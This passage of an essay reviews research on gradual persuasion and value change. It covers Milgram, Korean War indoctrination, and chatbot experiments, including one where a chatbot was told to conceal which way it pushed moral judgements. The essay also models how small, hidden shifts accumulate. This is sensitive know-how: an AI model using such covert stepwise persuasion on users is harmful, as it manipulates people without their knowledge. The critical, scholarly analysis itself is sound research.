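Writing the essay did have an effect. In a third group, students wrote about other topics for the university to look into, and their support for the policy rose by only 0.47 points, so arguing for the policy added about half a point on a nine-point scale. The students still strongly opposed it, averaging about 2.6.

Dissonance may not have caused even this half-point. Students who argued against their own views reported more conflict and discomfort than those who wrote about something else, as the theory predicts. But among students who had a choice, those who felt most uncomfortable ended up less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what we would expect if people change their minds to relieve discomfort. Perhaps the students persuaded themselves by thinking of reasons to support it.

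Defenders of the theory replied that students in the low-choice group still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that this is possible. But they found nine earlier studies whose low-choice groups had felt even freer, and researchers had counted those results as support for dissonance. They also list the sizes of more than a hundred earlier experiments, most of which had between 10 and 25 people in each condition, compared with 1,274 in the replication. The experiment on which the replication was modelled had 10 per condition and reported a *d* of 2.40, an implausibly large effect for writing a short essay.

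Dissonance theory may still be right, since Vaidis and colleagues tested only one way of producing dissonance. Getting someone to argue for the other side seems to move their attitude slightly, but persuaders now have little good evidence that making the person feel they chose freely moves it further.

### Whether one bad act leads to another

People often describe corruption as a series of small steps. For example, an accountant might round up an expense claim, then invent one, and within a few years be stealing from the company. If people's actions change how they see themselves, a small dishonest act should make a larger one more likely.

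Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined experiments on what people do after a good or a bad act. One analysis covered 31,242 people who had performed, remembered or imagined doing something good, and the other covered 14,443 who had done the same with something bad. There are four possible patterns:

| First act | What becomes more likely | Name | What Ferguson and colleagues found |
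|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Behaving worse | Moral licensing | Reliable only when the second act was something bad, such as cheating |
| Good | Behaving well again | Positive consistency | Reliable only in foot-in-the-door studies with prosocial requests |
| Bad | Behaving better | Moral compensation | Reliable only when the second act was something good, such as helping |
| Bad | Behaving badly again | Negative consistency | Not reliable under any conditions |

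Ferguson and colleagues use Hedges' *g*, a version of Cohen's *d* with a correction for small samples. In their analysis of good first acts, a positive number means licensing and a negative number means consistency. The foot-in-the-door result, *g* = −0.44, therefore means that the technique worked, because people who had agreed to one favour were more likely to agree to another.

Outside the foot-in-the-door studies, a good first act made almost no difference to later good behaviour (*g* = 0.03). This is hard to explain with self-perception theory, which would predict that doing or remembering a good deed has much the same effect in both kinds of study. Ferguson and colleagues suggest it might matter that foot-in-the-door studies always involve the same type of behaviour, helping, and always move from a smaller request to a larger one. Both features are also typical of incremental persuasion.

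The evidence for licensing is weaker than it looks. In a 2001 experiment by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, people who had the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were then more willing to favour a white or male job candidate. The original effect was large (*d* = 0.87), but a replication with more than 3,000 people found a *d* of 0.15. Across the combined studies in which the second act was bad, licensing had a *g* of 0.25, which fell to about zero when Ferguson and colleagues corrected for studies that may have gone unpublished. The foot-in-the-door effect did not shrink under the same corrections, but most studies of it are small and many are old.

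After a bad act, people were more likely to do something good (*g* = 0.27). If this is how people usually behave, a first small wrong is as likely to lead someone to behave better as to behave worse. The accountant who rounded up the claim, for example, might feel guilty and stay late to help a colleague.

But someone who compensates by helping a colleague can still round up the next claim too. Ferguson and colleagues also included only experiments in which both acts took place in the same session, partly because anything might happen between sessions. In real corruption, a person has months to get used to what they have done, find justifications and discover that nobody noticed. Other people are often involved too, such as a manager who asks for slightly more each time and can threaten to reveal what has already happened.

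These experiments are evidence against the idea that one bad act is enough to lead to progressively worse ones. They provide much less evidence about what happens when a persuader chooses each next step and keeps asking.

### Fifteen volts at a time

Stanley Milgram ran his obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. Participants thought they were helping with research on memory. An experimenter told them to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, and to move up one switch each time. The 30 switches went from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In the first version that Milgram published, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts, although the man pounded on the wall at 300 and soon stopped answering.

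Milgram thought the gradual increase in voltage partly explained why people kept obeying. Someone who has just given a shock of 195 volts has no obvious reason to refuse 210. Stopping would more or less mean admitting that the last shock was wrong, and perhaps all the earlier ones too. Other psychologists have described the procedure as a series of foot-in-the-door requests.

Other versions of Milgram's experiment cast doubt on how much the small steps could influence people without an experimenter in the room giving orders. In one, participants had the same switches and heard the same protests, but they chose the level of every shock themselves. Only one of 40 went to 450 volts, and the average maximum was below 90. If giving one shock were enough to lead people to the next level, many more would have gone up the scale. In another version, the experimenter left the room and gave his orders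 by telephone, and the share of participants who obeyed to the end fell to about one in five. The steps were the same size as before, so they can't explain the drop.

Dominic Packer compared eight versions of the experiment in 2008 and found that participants who disobeyed were most likely to do so at 150 volts. In the versions where participants could hear the man's words, this was when he first demanded to be let out. The step from 135 to 150 volts was the same size as the others, but his demand gave people a new reason to stop. In one of these versions, 33 of 40 people continued past that point, and 26 of those 33 went to the end. This might be because continuing had removed their best excuse for stopping, or because the people most willing to refuse had already left.

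The gradual steps may still have been necessary. Many people might have walked out if the experimenter had told them to start at 450 volts. But none of Milgram's versions tested this, so we can't tell from his results how much the small steps increased obedience beyond the effect of the orders.

The experiments are also about obedience, and give no reason to think that participants' values changed. Many sweated, trembled and argued with the experimenter while they kept pressing the switches. They seem to have still believed it was wrong to hurt the man, which is why the experience was so distressing.

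### Prisoners in the Korean War

During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried for months or years to change what prisoners believed, and they deliberately used small steps. The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed American prisoners as they returned in 1953, and in a 1956 article he described a technique he called the pacing of demands. The captors began with trivial requests and made more important ones as the prisoners got used to responding.

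A prisoner might first have to admit that America had some faults, which is hard to deny. According to Global Dashboard, a blog on international affairs, the captors then had him write out and sign a list of the faults, and later share his views in a discussion group or on the radio. They also held essay competitions with small prizes, such as a few cigarettes or some fruit. Someone who wrote a pro-communist essay for so little could hardly claim that he did it for the prize. By Schein's account, most prisoners collaborated at some point, usually in ways that seemed trivial to them but that the Chinese could use.

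However, the small steps were only part of what happened to these men. Hunger, cold and disease had killed a large share of the prisoners, especially in the first winter. The captors separated officers and natural leaders from the rest, recruited informers, and held back letters from home. Prisoners could no longer trust one another enough to agree that the lectures were nonsense. Men who resisted could lose food or medical care, and nobody could leave. Any of these could produce collaboration on its own. Since no camp used the gradual demands without captivity, or captivity without the rest of the programme, it is impossible to tell how much the steps contributed.

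The political lessons were also distinct from interrogation. Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman* summarises the psychologist's 1956 account of how interrogators obtained false confessions, including admissions of biological warfare. They isolated prisoners, kept them cold, restrained them for long periods and stopped them from sleeping. According to Biderman, the prisoners said whatever would make the treatment end. American airmen who had confessed to biological warfare withdrew their statements after they returned, although by then they had strong reasons to do so.

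Signed petitions and recorded appeals for peace are therefore evidence of what prisoners were willing to do in the camps, but only weak evidence of what they believed. In *Coercive Persuasion*, Schein recalls concluding from his interviews that the feared programme of "brainwashing" was more of an intensive indoctrination. It mostly failed to convert people, even though it had far more control over their lives than any ordinary persuader has. When the prisoners could choose, about 4,400 Americans went home and 21, fewer than one in 200, refused.

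The figure is only a rough measure of lasting change. Some of the 21 may have stayed because they feared punishment for collaborating, and some of those who went home may have kept some of what they had learned. Nobody had measured the men's values before their capture. Still, most of the prisoners took at least one of the small steps, and hardly any made the larger change the steps were meant to produce. Most of the 21 eventually left China.

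## Whether persuasion reaches values or only opinions

The Chinese captors controlled their prisoners' food, letters and company for months or years, yet hardly any of the men chose to stay. This may be because values are hard to change, even for a persuader with that much power.

Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, gave four groups of people a values questionnaire twice and correlated the two sets of scores. If everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else, the correlation would be 1. Among 811 school pupils in and around Germany and two groups of British students, correlations for the ten values ranged from 0.48 to 0.76 over periods of three months to a year. Among 135 Australian adults, who answered a different questionnaire twice, two years apart, they ranged from 0.26 to 0.58. Part of the gap below 1 comes from imprecise questionnaires,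 so people's values were probably more stable than they appear here.

A correlation also misses any change that everyone shares. Over the school year, the pupils kept roughly the same places relative to one another, but on average they came to put more weight on power and achievement and less on benevolence and universalism.

Bardi and colleagues asked the Australians which major events they had been through, from the death of a spouse to a change of school. The values of people who had been through more upheaval changed more, but the correlation was only 0.25, so upheaval accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation. Age mattered less. The amount of upheaval did not predict which values would rise. Tradition, for instance, became more important to some people after major events and less important to others.

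When one value rose, the values opposite it on Schwartz's circle tended to fall, as his theory predicts. Centring the scores doesn't explain this by itself, because a rise in power could then have been offset by a fall in hedonism as easily as by a fall in benevolence.

With only two measurements, a lasting change looks the same as a passing one. Bardi and colleagues mention a study in which security values rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later returned to their earlier level.

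### Changing a value on purpose

Starting in 1966, the psychologist Milton Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University tried to change people's values by making them dissatisfied with themselves. He thought a person has many thousands of attitudes but only a few dozen values, and that the values shape the attitudes. Changing one value might therefore change many opinions at once, whereas a persuader who starts with opinions works in the opposite direction.

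In his method, called self-confrontation, students ranked a list of values. According to McLellan, who tested the parts of the procedure separately, they then received their own rankings, those of their peers, and the experimenter's interpretation. According to Brown's *Attitude Change and Values* (1972), the experimenter told students who ranked freedom high and equality low that they cared about freedom for themselves but not for other people, and that opponents of civil rights had the largest gap between the two rankings.

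Students tended to rank equality higher afterwards. Bardi and Goodwin report in *The Dual Route to Value Change* that the size of the change did not depend on whether students thought the information was valid or accepted the interpretation. Either the method can change the values of people who don't find it convincing, or some students had only learned which answer would make them look bad.

Later experimenters tried many other methods. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews 25 experiments from 14 articles. Participants listed reasons for their values, watched scenes from a film or thought about their own deaths. In one case, four people spent 180 days in a sealed space-station simulation. Most of the changes in values were small to medium.

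Russo and colleagues point out that most participants were undergraduates and that failed experiments may have gone unpublished. Only two of the articles looked for effects weeks or months later. In one, participants imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values, and rated the values as more important immediately afterwards. Three months later, only protecting the environment, social justice and social order were still rated as more important than before.

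The other article, *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others* (Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, 2014), describes a 30-minute exercise meant to make students care more about helping people. Students read evidence that helping others is good for the helper, and that people are more helpful than most of us assume. They ticked off kind things they had done, described one in detail, and wrote an essay to convince a panel of reviewers that benevolence matters. A control group did similar exercises about personality.

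In the first experiment, with 36 students, benevolence rose after the exercise (*d* = 0.53). In another, with 58 students, it was higher four weeks after the exercise than before it (*d* = 0.43). The experiments involved different students, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the change faded. The exercise also made students more willing to volunteer, so it affected more than their answers to a questionnaire.

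A half-hour exercise can therefore change a value for at least a month. But most people already approve of helping others, and Bardi and Goodwin expect persuasion to work best on values that a person already holds fairly strongly or has no firm view about. It would probably be harder to make the same students care more about power. The exercise also argued for the value openly, whereas incremental persuasion would have to influence it through a series of smaller changes.

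### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report that a chatbot changed people's moral judgements in five-minute conversations. They recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one because of incomplete data. Each participant read eight short descriptions of questionable behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated how immoral each was from 1 to 9.

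After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot. In four conversations the chatbot tried to shift the rating, and in the other four it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. The participant then rated the behaviour again, and 47 participants rated all eight descriptions once more about two weeks later.

The persuasive chatbot's instructions resembled incremental persuasion on a small scale. It was supposed to ask for the person's reasons, offer a small comparison, invite a minor adjustment, and never reveal which way it was pushing. It argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5, for strictness if it was below 5, and for a randomly chosen side if it was exactly 5.

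| Conversation | First rating | Straight afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The problem with this design is regression to the mean. Suppose a student usually rates promoting a relative at about 6.5, but rates it 7.5 after reading about a corruption scandal that morning. The next rating will probably be closer to 6.5, with or without a chatbot. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Since the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, this return toward the student's usual rating would look like successful persuasion.

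Comparing the persuasive conversations with all the neutral ones doesn't control for regression to the mean. The neutral group includes both high and low first ratings, so the falls and rises largely cancel out, and the average would barely change even if individual ratings regressed a lot.

Teng and colleagues address this in a supplementary analysis that separates neutral ratings that started above 5 from those that started below it. Right after the conversation, neither group of neutral ratings had changed significantly, while the persuaded ratings had moved in both directions. The immediate effect therefore looks real, although the neutral ratings may have held steady partly because people remembered the number they gave five minutes earlier.

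The two-week result is much less secure. By then the neutral ratings that had started high had also fallen significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between the two had narrowed. Teng and colleagues take the stability of the lowered ratings as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But they don't compare the total change from the first rating to the last for scenarios that started equally high. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the chatbot had a lasting effect or only brought forward a fall that would have happened anyway.

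The claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks has even less support. The later effect sizes are larger, but the ratings did not change significantly between the second and third measurements.

The effects also sound larger than they are. For leniency, Teng and colleagues report a *d* of 0.83 straight afterwards and 1.05 two weeks later. Selecting only scenarios with high first ratings narrows the spread of scores, which raises *d*. Dividing the same half-point change by the spread of the neutral ratings gives a *d* of about 0.4.

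The experiment also doesn't separate persuasion from reflection. People in the neutral conversations didn't discuss the behaviour, so some of the movement towards the middle may have come from thinking about the behaviour for five minutes. A chatbot that discussed the manager without taking a side would have been a better comparison.

### What a changed verdict means

Someone can judge the manager less harshly without valuing fairness any less. Their beliefs about the case may have changed, for example if they now suspect that the relative was the only candidate or that the manager's own boss insisted. The chatbot was instructed to bring up pressure on the wrongdoer, missing information and whether the harm could be undone, all of which encourage this kind of rethinking.

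The results on punishment also count against a deep change. Participants' ratings of how much punishment each person deserved shifted slightly right after the persuasive conversations, but two weeks later they did not differ overall from ratings in the neutral condition. When the chatbot argued for leniency, participants did not significantly reduce the punishment at any point, even though they rated the act as less immoral. Teng and colleagues reply that the chatbot had instructions to change only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a separate kind of judgement. Both points are reasonable, but a change in a value should also affect judgements that the persuader did not target.

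Teng and colleagues also gave people the same eight descriptions each time. If participants had judged new cases of favouritism more leniently, that would have suggested a more general change. A values questionnaire would have helped too, particularly one that made people choose between fairness and loyalty. Without either, the experiment is evidence about moral opinions, even though the paper's title includes the word "values".

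### A chatbot with no side to take

Rahman and colleagues did measure values, and their chatbots were not trying to persuade anyone. The researchers asked 200 American adults to write advice on real dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. In another, a young man with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation.

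Participants worked through three dilemmas in one session and completed one third of the PVQ-RR after each. They had no AI help with the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them reason without recommending anything or arguing for any value. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations in the dilemma.

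After the second dilemma, people who had talked to a chatbot put more weight on personal goals, such as success and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and helping others. Compared with the readers, the shift was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini, or a *d* of 0.37 to 0.51. Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, the group of values containing power and achievement. Before centring, ratings of concern for others fell by at most 0.2 points on the six-point scale, so people mainly reported caring more about success, and not much less about others.

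After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the chatbot users differed from the readers by less than 0.1 points. The gap closed partly because the readers had also been drifting slowly towards personal goals.

The change of subject, rather than the six minutes that passed, may explain why the shift wore off. A person who has just discussed a promotion may have success in mind until the next dilemma gives them something else to think about. The shift might have lasted longer if the third task had been about the same job offer. The conversations also took nearly four minutes longer than the reading, so extra thinking time could explain some of the original effect.

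Rahman and colleagues did not score which side people took in their advice, so it is unclear whether the shift affected any decision. They suspect the common direction reflects the Western, individualist leanings other researchers have found in these models, but their experiment did not test this.

| | Teng and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | How immoral eight particular acts were | How much they resembled people with various values |
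| What the chatbot aimed for | A shift in a set direction | Better reasoning, with no recommendation |
| What the control group did | Talked about an unrelated topic | Read AI-written points about the same dilemma |
| Time until the last measurement | Two weeks | One more task, about six minutes |
| Result at the end | Ratings still lower or higher, possibly through regression to the mean | Almost no difference from the control group |

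The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that changes in moral verdicts last and changes in value priorities don't. A persuasive chatbot might have changed priorities for longer, and verdicts about the scenarios might have shifted back if the control group had discussed the scenarios too. Rahman and colleagues also used the stricter control, which removes the effect of just reading an AI's points. Neither experiment had a chatbot try to change a value and then measured that value weeks later. Arieli and colleagues came closest to this, but they didn't use a chatbot.

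### How changed opinions might change a value

Opinions can change a great deal without values changing to match. *Stability and Change in American Value Priorities, 1968-1981* covers a period in which Americans' attitudes became much less racist. Over the same years, equality lost more importance than any other value, although people who valued equality had tended to hold antiracist attitudes. These national trends show that a society can become more favourable to particular forms of equality while ranking the general value lower, though they don't show that the same individuals moved in both directions.

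A persuader who works on opinions would therefore need the changes to spread, which might happen if people generalise from cases. Three of the descriptions that Teng and colleagues used involve favouritism: the manager who promotes a relative, a judge who hears a friend's criminal case, and a player who passes the ball only to close friends. Someone who has excused all three, perhaps starting with the player, might conclude that they care more about loyalty than impartiality.

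Research on values as "truisms" makes this more plausible. Many people have never had to defend their values, so they have few arguments ready. Bardi and Goodwin cite experiments in which just asking people to give reasons for a value changed how important they thought it was, unless they already had good support for it. Russo and colleagues describe another experiment in which people viewed equality less favourably and with less confidence after reading a message attacking it.

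This seems to conflict with Bardi and Goodwin's view that people resist attacks on their values even more than attacks on their attitudes, because values are closer to who they are. Both could be true, since a student with no arguments for equality may waver for an afternoon in a laboratory, then go back to a life in which friends, habits and memories all support the old view. For this reason, Bardi and Goodwin expect most changes to be temporary. They think a lasting change usually requires repeated challenges to the value in the same direction. A persuader with a long series of cases could provide them.

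But people can also treat each case as an exception. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants weighed protecting the environment against economic gain, and the importance they gave to each value varied with the details of the scenario. Someone who can adjust their priorities for one case doesn't need to change them in general. None of these experiments changed a whole set of verdicts and then checked whether the underlying value had changed, so the evidence that changes in verdicts generalise to values is indirect.

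Opinions might also affect values through self-image. People who repeatedly defend leniency or act on it may decide that they are forgiving by nature. Bardi and Goodwin propose that consistent behaviour can change values in this way, as Bem's self-perception theory would suggest. Rokeach's experiments are the best evidence that self-image matters, although he threatened participants' self-image directly instead of through a series of opinions.

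In *Value incoherence precedes value change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) followed children and adolescents in 13 samples from seven cultures to see whether tension between a person's values leads to change outside the laboratory. They found that values which fitted together badly tended to change later. A persuader might create that kind of tension by getting someone to endorse opinions that conflict with a value they hold, but the person can remove it by dropping the new opinions. Derek Black gave up the racial beliefs and still wanted to be someone who followed the evidence. In the experiments on good and bad deeds, doing one good thing usually made almost no difference to whether people did another, so a single act probably isn't enough to change how people see themselves.

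The evidence is better for the influence of habits and the people around us. Bardi and Goodwin describe a ten-year study in which employees whose jobs required them to make their own decisions came to value self-direction more. Two studies of MBA students found that self-enhancement values rose during the course and concern for others fell. New employees' values also changed as they spent time with mentors. People seem to give more weight to values that their surroundings reward, and less to values they have no chance to act on. Security is an exception, because people usually care about it more when they lack it.

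These studies can't fully separate the effect of the surroundings from the kind of person who enters them. An ambitious student may choose business school and might have become more ambitious without it. But new surroundings do provide the repeated challenges that Bardi and Goodwin think lasting change requires, because colleagues, rules and rewards push in the same direction every day, even when nobody argues for the change.

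A persuader could use this by changing only the opinions that affect one decision, such as whether to take a job, join a group or move to another city. The person's values could begin to change only after the decision. But the new surroundings may change them in a direction nobody intended, just as upheaval in the Australians' lives changed some people's values one way and some the other. The Islamic State's online recruiters reduced that risk by trying to become the target's main company.

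## Whether small shifts last and add up

In the example of a person who moved from 0 to 85 in nineteen steps, none of the change faded between messages. Real attitudes often slip back after a conversation. How far a series of small steps can take someone depends on how much of each shift lasts and where the person slips back to.

### Why fading sets a limit

Suppose each message still moves the person 4.5 points, but half of their total movement disappears before the next one. The first message takes them to 4.5. They slip back to 2.25, and the second takes them to 6.75. They then slip to about 3.4, and the third takes them to about 7.9. The further they get from their starting point, the more they lose between messages. At 9 points they would lose 4.5, which is what the next message adds, so they never get past 9.

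Retention, *r*, is the share of the total that survives until the next message. If each message adds *d* points, the total gets closer and closer to

*d* / (1 − *r*)

| Retention between messages | Limit when each message adds 4.5 points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 22.5 |
| 0.9 | 45 |
| 0.95 | 90 |
| 1 | None |

Reaching 85 takes a retention of about 0.95, and even then the persuader needs 57 messages instead of 19.

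How much of a shift survives until the next message depends partly on how long the persuader waits. If half of a shift survives for a week, and it fades at a steady rate, about 91 per cent survives for a day. Weekly messages could then move a person by at most 9 points, but daily messages could move them by almost 48. This assumes that a daily message works as well as a weekly one. People may tire of the subject, and in one foot-in-the-door experiment a second request from the same person backfired when it came straight after the first.

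### When the anchor moves

So far the person has always slipped back towards the same anchor, the position they tend to return to. For example, someone who has long supported the death penalty might waver after a documentary about a wrongful conviction, then support it as strongly as ever a week later. But they might settle at a slightly weaker level of support, which would become their new anchor. If a second documentary made them waver again, they would slip back only as far as this new anchor.

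Suppose that after each message the anchor moves a tenth of the way to the person's current position, and half of the remaining distance then fades. The limit disappears:

| Messages | Fixed anchor, half survives | Moving anchor, half survives | Fixed anchor, 90% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 9.0 | 14.9 | 29.3 |
| 20 | 9.0 | 23.1 | 39.5 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 47.6 | 44.8 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 88.5 | 45.0 |

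With a moving anchor, the person passes 85 at the 96th message, even though half of the remaining distance fades each time. But after four messages they are only 1.3 points ahead of someone whose anchor is fixed, a difference that a short experiment could easily miss.

*Intransigence or compromise* (Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model of group discussions. Within a discussion, people stay partly attached to the opinion they arrived with, but each new discussion starts from the opinions people held at the end of the last. In the paper's example, one of five people starts at 1 and the other four at 0. Each person gives 10 per cent weight to their opening view and 90 per cent to the group's average. In a single discussion, the dissenter would settle at 0.28 and the others at 0.18, however long they talked. But if they keep meeting, the gap shrinks to a tenth of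 its size each time, and everyone soon agrees on 0.2.

Wang and colleagues then add a vote after each discussion, and anyone too far from the result refuses to compromise in the next discussion. The dissenter now stays at 1 until the others have come close, and the group ends up at about 0.71. So someone who holds their position while other people's anchors keep moving can get most of what they want. This is a mathematical result about hypothetical people, but it shows how much the outcome can depend on whether the starting point resets.

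Much of the disagreement about incremental persuasion is over whether people's anchors move. If anchors are fixed and shifts fade, a persuader has to keep working just to hold someone a short distance from their old view, and the person goes back to it when the persuader stops. If each attempt moves the anchor even slightly, the persuader can take someone a long way, as long as the person keeps listening.

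Surveys that question the same people repeatedly give some idea of how often anchors move in ordinary life. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compared two explanations for changes in people's answers. Either people update their views and keep the new ones, or they have settled dispositions and their answers vary around a fixed baseline. The second explanation fitted somewhat better across 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) applied another method to more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

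Those surveys followed people for only a few years. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts them with longer-running studies, which increasingly find changes after major life transitions. Both sets of findings can be true if anchors rarely move by themselves but can move when someone's circumstances change. Neither set covers people whom someone is steadily trying to persuade.

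### What remains after a single attempt

The effect of political advertising fades quickly. In 2006 Alan Gerber and colleagues worked with the re-election campaign of the governor of Texas, Rick Perry, to randomize when television advertisements started in different areas and how many ran. The advertisements had a strong effect on voters' preferences, but it soon disappeared. In *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), Seth Hill and colleagues studied the American elections of 2000 and 2006 and found that most of the effect of advertising also faded quickly, though some of it lasted for at least six weeks in the presidential race.

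The effects of some conversations last much longer. In deep canvassing, a campaigner goes door to door, asks people about their views without judging them, and exchanges personal stories with them. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested the method in South Florida in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Canvassers spoke to 501 voters for about ten minutes each, either about transgender people or, in the control group, about recycling. Voters who discussed transgender people became less prejudiced, and the difference was still there three months later. They were also more supportive of a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed them arguments against it.

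The effects can be much smaller. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) reports three more experiments, in which 230 canvassers spoke to 6,869 voters about unauthorised immigrants or transgender people. In the first, conversations in which people exchanged stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months, but the effect was small (*d* = 0.08). Otherwise identical conversations that used only arguments had no effect.

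Arguments alone can have lasting effects on beliefs about other subjects. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. A chatbot based on GPT-4 then argued against those reasons in a three-round conversation. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction was about as large two months later.

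One possible explanation is that the chatbot gave people information they could not easily dismiss. Someone who believes that the US government destroyed the Twin Towers, because jet fuel can't melt steel, may learn that steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. Unless they forget this or find a reply, they have no obvious reason to return to the old belief. A campaign advertisement that creates a warm feeling about a governor gives the viewer much less information to remember. If this is right, a persuader could move anchors most easily where people's views rest on specific factual claims, as Derek Black's views on race and IQ did. Values are probably harder to change this way, because no single fact can show that loyalty matters less than fairness.

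### A follow-up at eighteen weeks

Most researchers who follow up with participants do so once, but Sheen (2025) did so three times in a master's thesis, *Durable attitude change using active processing*. In the first of its two experiments, participants talked for about four minutes with a GPT-3.5 chatbot, which argued that people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. A control group spent the same time writing a paragraph about their own view. Everyone rated the idea on a nine-point scale before and after, and again one, seven and eighteen weeks later.

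| Time of measurement | People who answered | Difference in attitude change from the control group (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight afterwards | 632 | 0.42 | Yes |
| One week | 499 | 0.26 | Yes |
| Seven weeks | 449 | 0.14 | No |
| Eighteen weeks | 350 | 0.13 | No |

Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change lasted for eighteen weeks. The people who had talked to the chatbot had risen significantly, from 3.95 to 4.27, and the control group had not changed significantly. But this is not enough evidence that the chatbot caused a lasting change. The chatbot group would have to have changed significantly more than the control group, and at seven and eighteen weeks it had not.

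The experiment also can't show that the effect had gone, because only about 85 people from the control group answered at eighteen weeks, too few to reliably detect a small difference. In a second experiment, with GPT-4o and two topics, the effect also shrank quickly, from *d* = 0.36 straight after the conversation to a non-significant 0.13 a week later.

Results from other follow-ups of a single conversation with an AI vary just as widely. In the experiment by Teng and colleagues, moral judgements were still different after two weeks, though regression to the mean may explain part of that. In *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, Sevi and Mekik had GPT-4 challenge people's political views. This reduced people's confidence in those views by about 4 percentage points, and the effect persisted 10 to 21 days later. The longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert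 humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), found that 14 per cent of an AI's effect on political attitudes remained after five to ten months.

### Why one follow-up is not enough

A later measurement usually can't show whether the anchor moved. In a side experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot presented social media favourably to some people and gave others a balanced account. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, or 60 per cent of the original.

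This could mean that the shift was fading steadily, keeping about 84 per cent of its size from one week to the next. If so, and if the anchor stayed fixed, weekly conversations could move people at most about six times as far as the first one did. But the same two figures would also result if the anchor had moved 60 per cent of the way, so that the shift faded quickly at first and then stopped. In that case, further conversations might have no such limit.

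To tell these apart, researchers have to keep measuring until the effect either disappears or levels off. Sheen's results at seven and eighteen weeks are almost the same, as we would expect if the anchor had moved, but both estimates are too uncertain to rule out a true effect of zero.

Proof that one shift lasted would not show that several add up. A second conversation may repeat the first, the person may become suspicious, or the people who were easy to move may already have moved. In the formula, *d* may shrink with each step, and the total can then stop growing even if no earlier shift fades. To test whether shifts add up, researchers have to try repeatedly to persuade the same people and compare them with people who received fewer attempts. Hackenburg and colleagues name this as a subject for future research. Few experiments come close, and each of the three below leaves out something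 important.

### Four weeks of talking about one topic

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) reports on 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with a chatbot. Each person kept the same chatbot and discussed the same topic throughout, either climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After every conversation, they rated on a 100-point scale how convinced they still were by their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their views.

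*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) sorts these ratings into five bands, from very low to very high. From one week to the next, most people stayed in the same band or moved to a neighbouring one. People who were strongly convinced of their initial arguments rarely became much less convinced. People's ratings of how much the conversation had changed their views varied more, and were higher among those who trusted AI. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that people may find an AI's arguments forceful and feel that it has influenced them, even though their position hasn't changed.

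This is weak evidence for fixed anchors. Participants judged for themselves how much they had changed, and they did not rate their conviction before the first conversation, so the starting figure already includes any effect of that conversation. There was also no comparison group that did not talk to an AI. Slow, successful persuasion would consist of small moves between neighbouring bands, so finding few large jumps doesn't count against it.

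The conversations were also nothing like a campaign of small steps, because the chatbots' hidden instructions did not give them a position to lead people towards or tell them to build on the previous week. The instructions were to point out fallacies in the user's first message, keep replies short and not let the user change the subject. The website also showed users cards that encouraged them to challenge the chatbot, for example by asking whether it was sure, which probably helped them defend their original views. The conversations took place in spring 2025, and the chatbots, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are far behind those available at the end of 2026.

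Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations. They may have been unusually patient, or unusually comfortable with a chatbot that argued with them.

### Five rounds of a cooperation game

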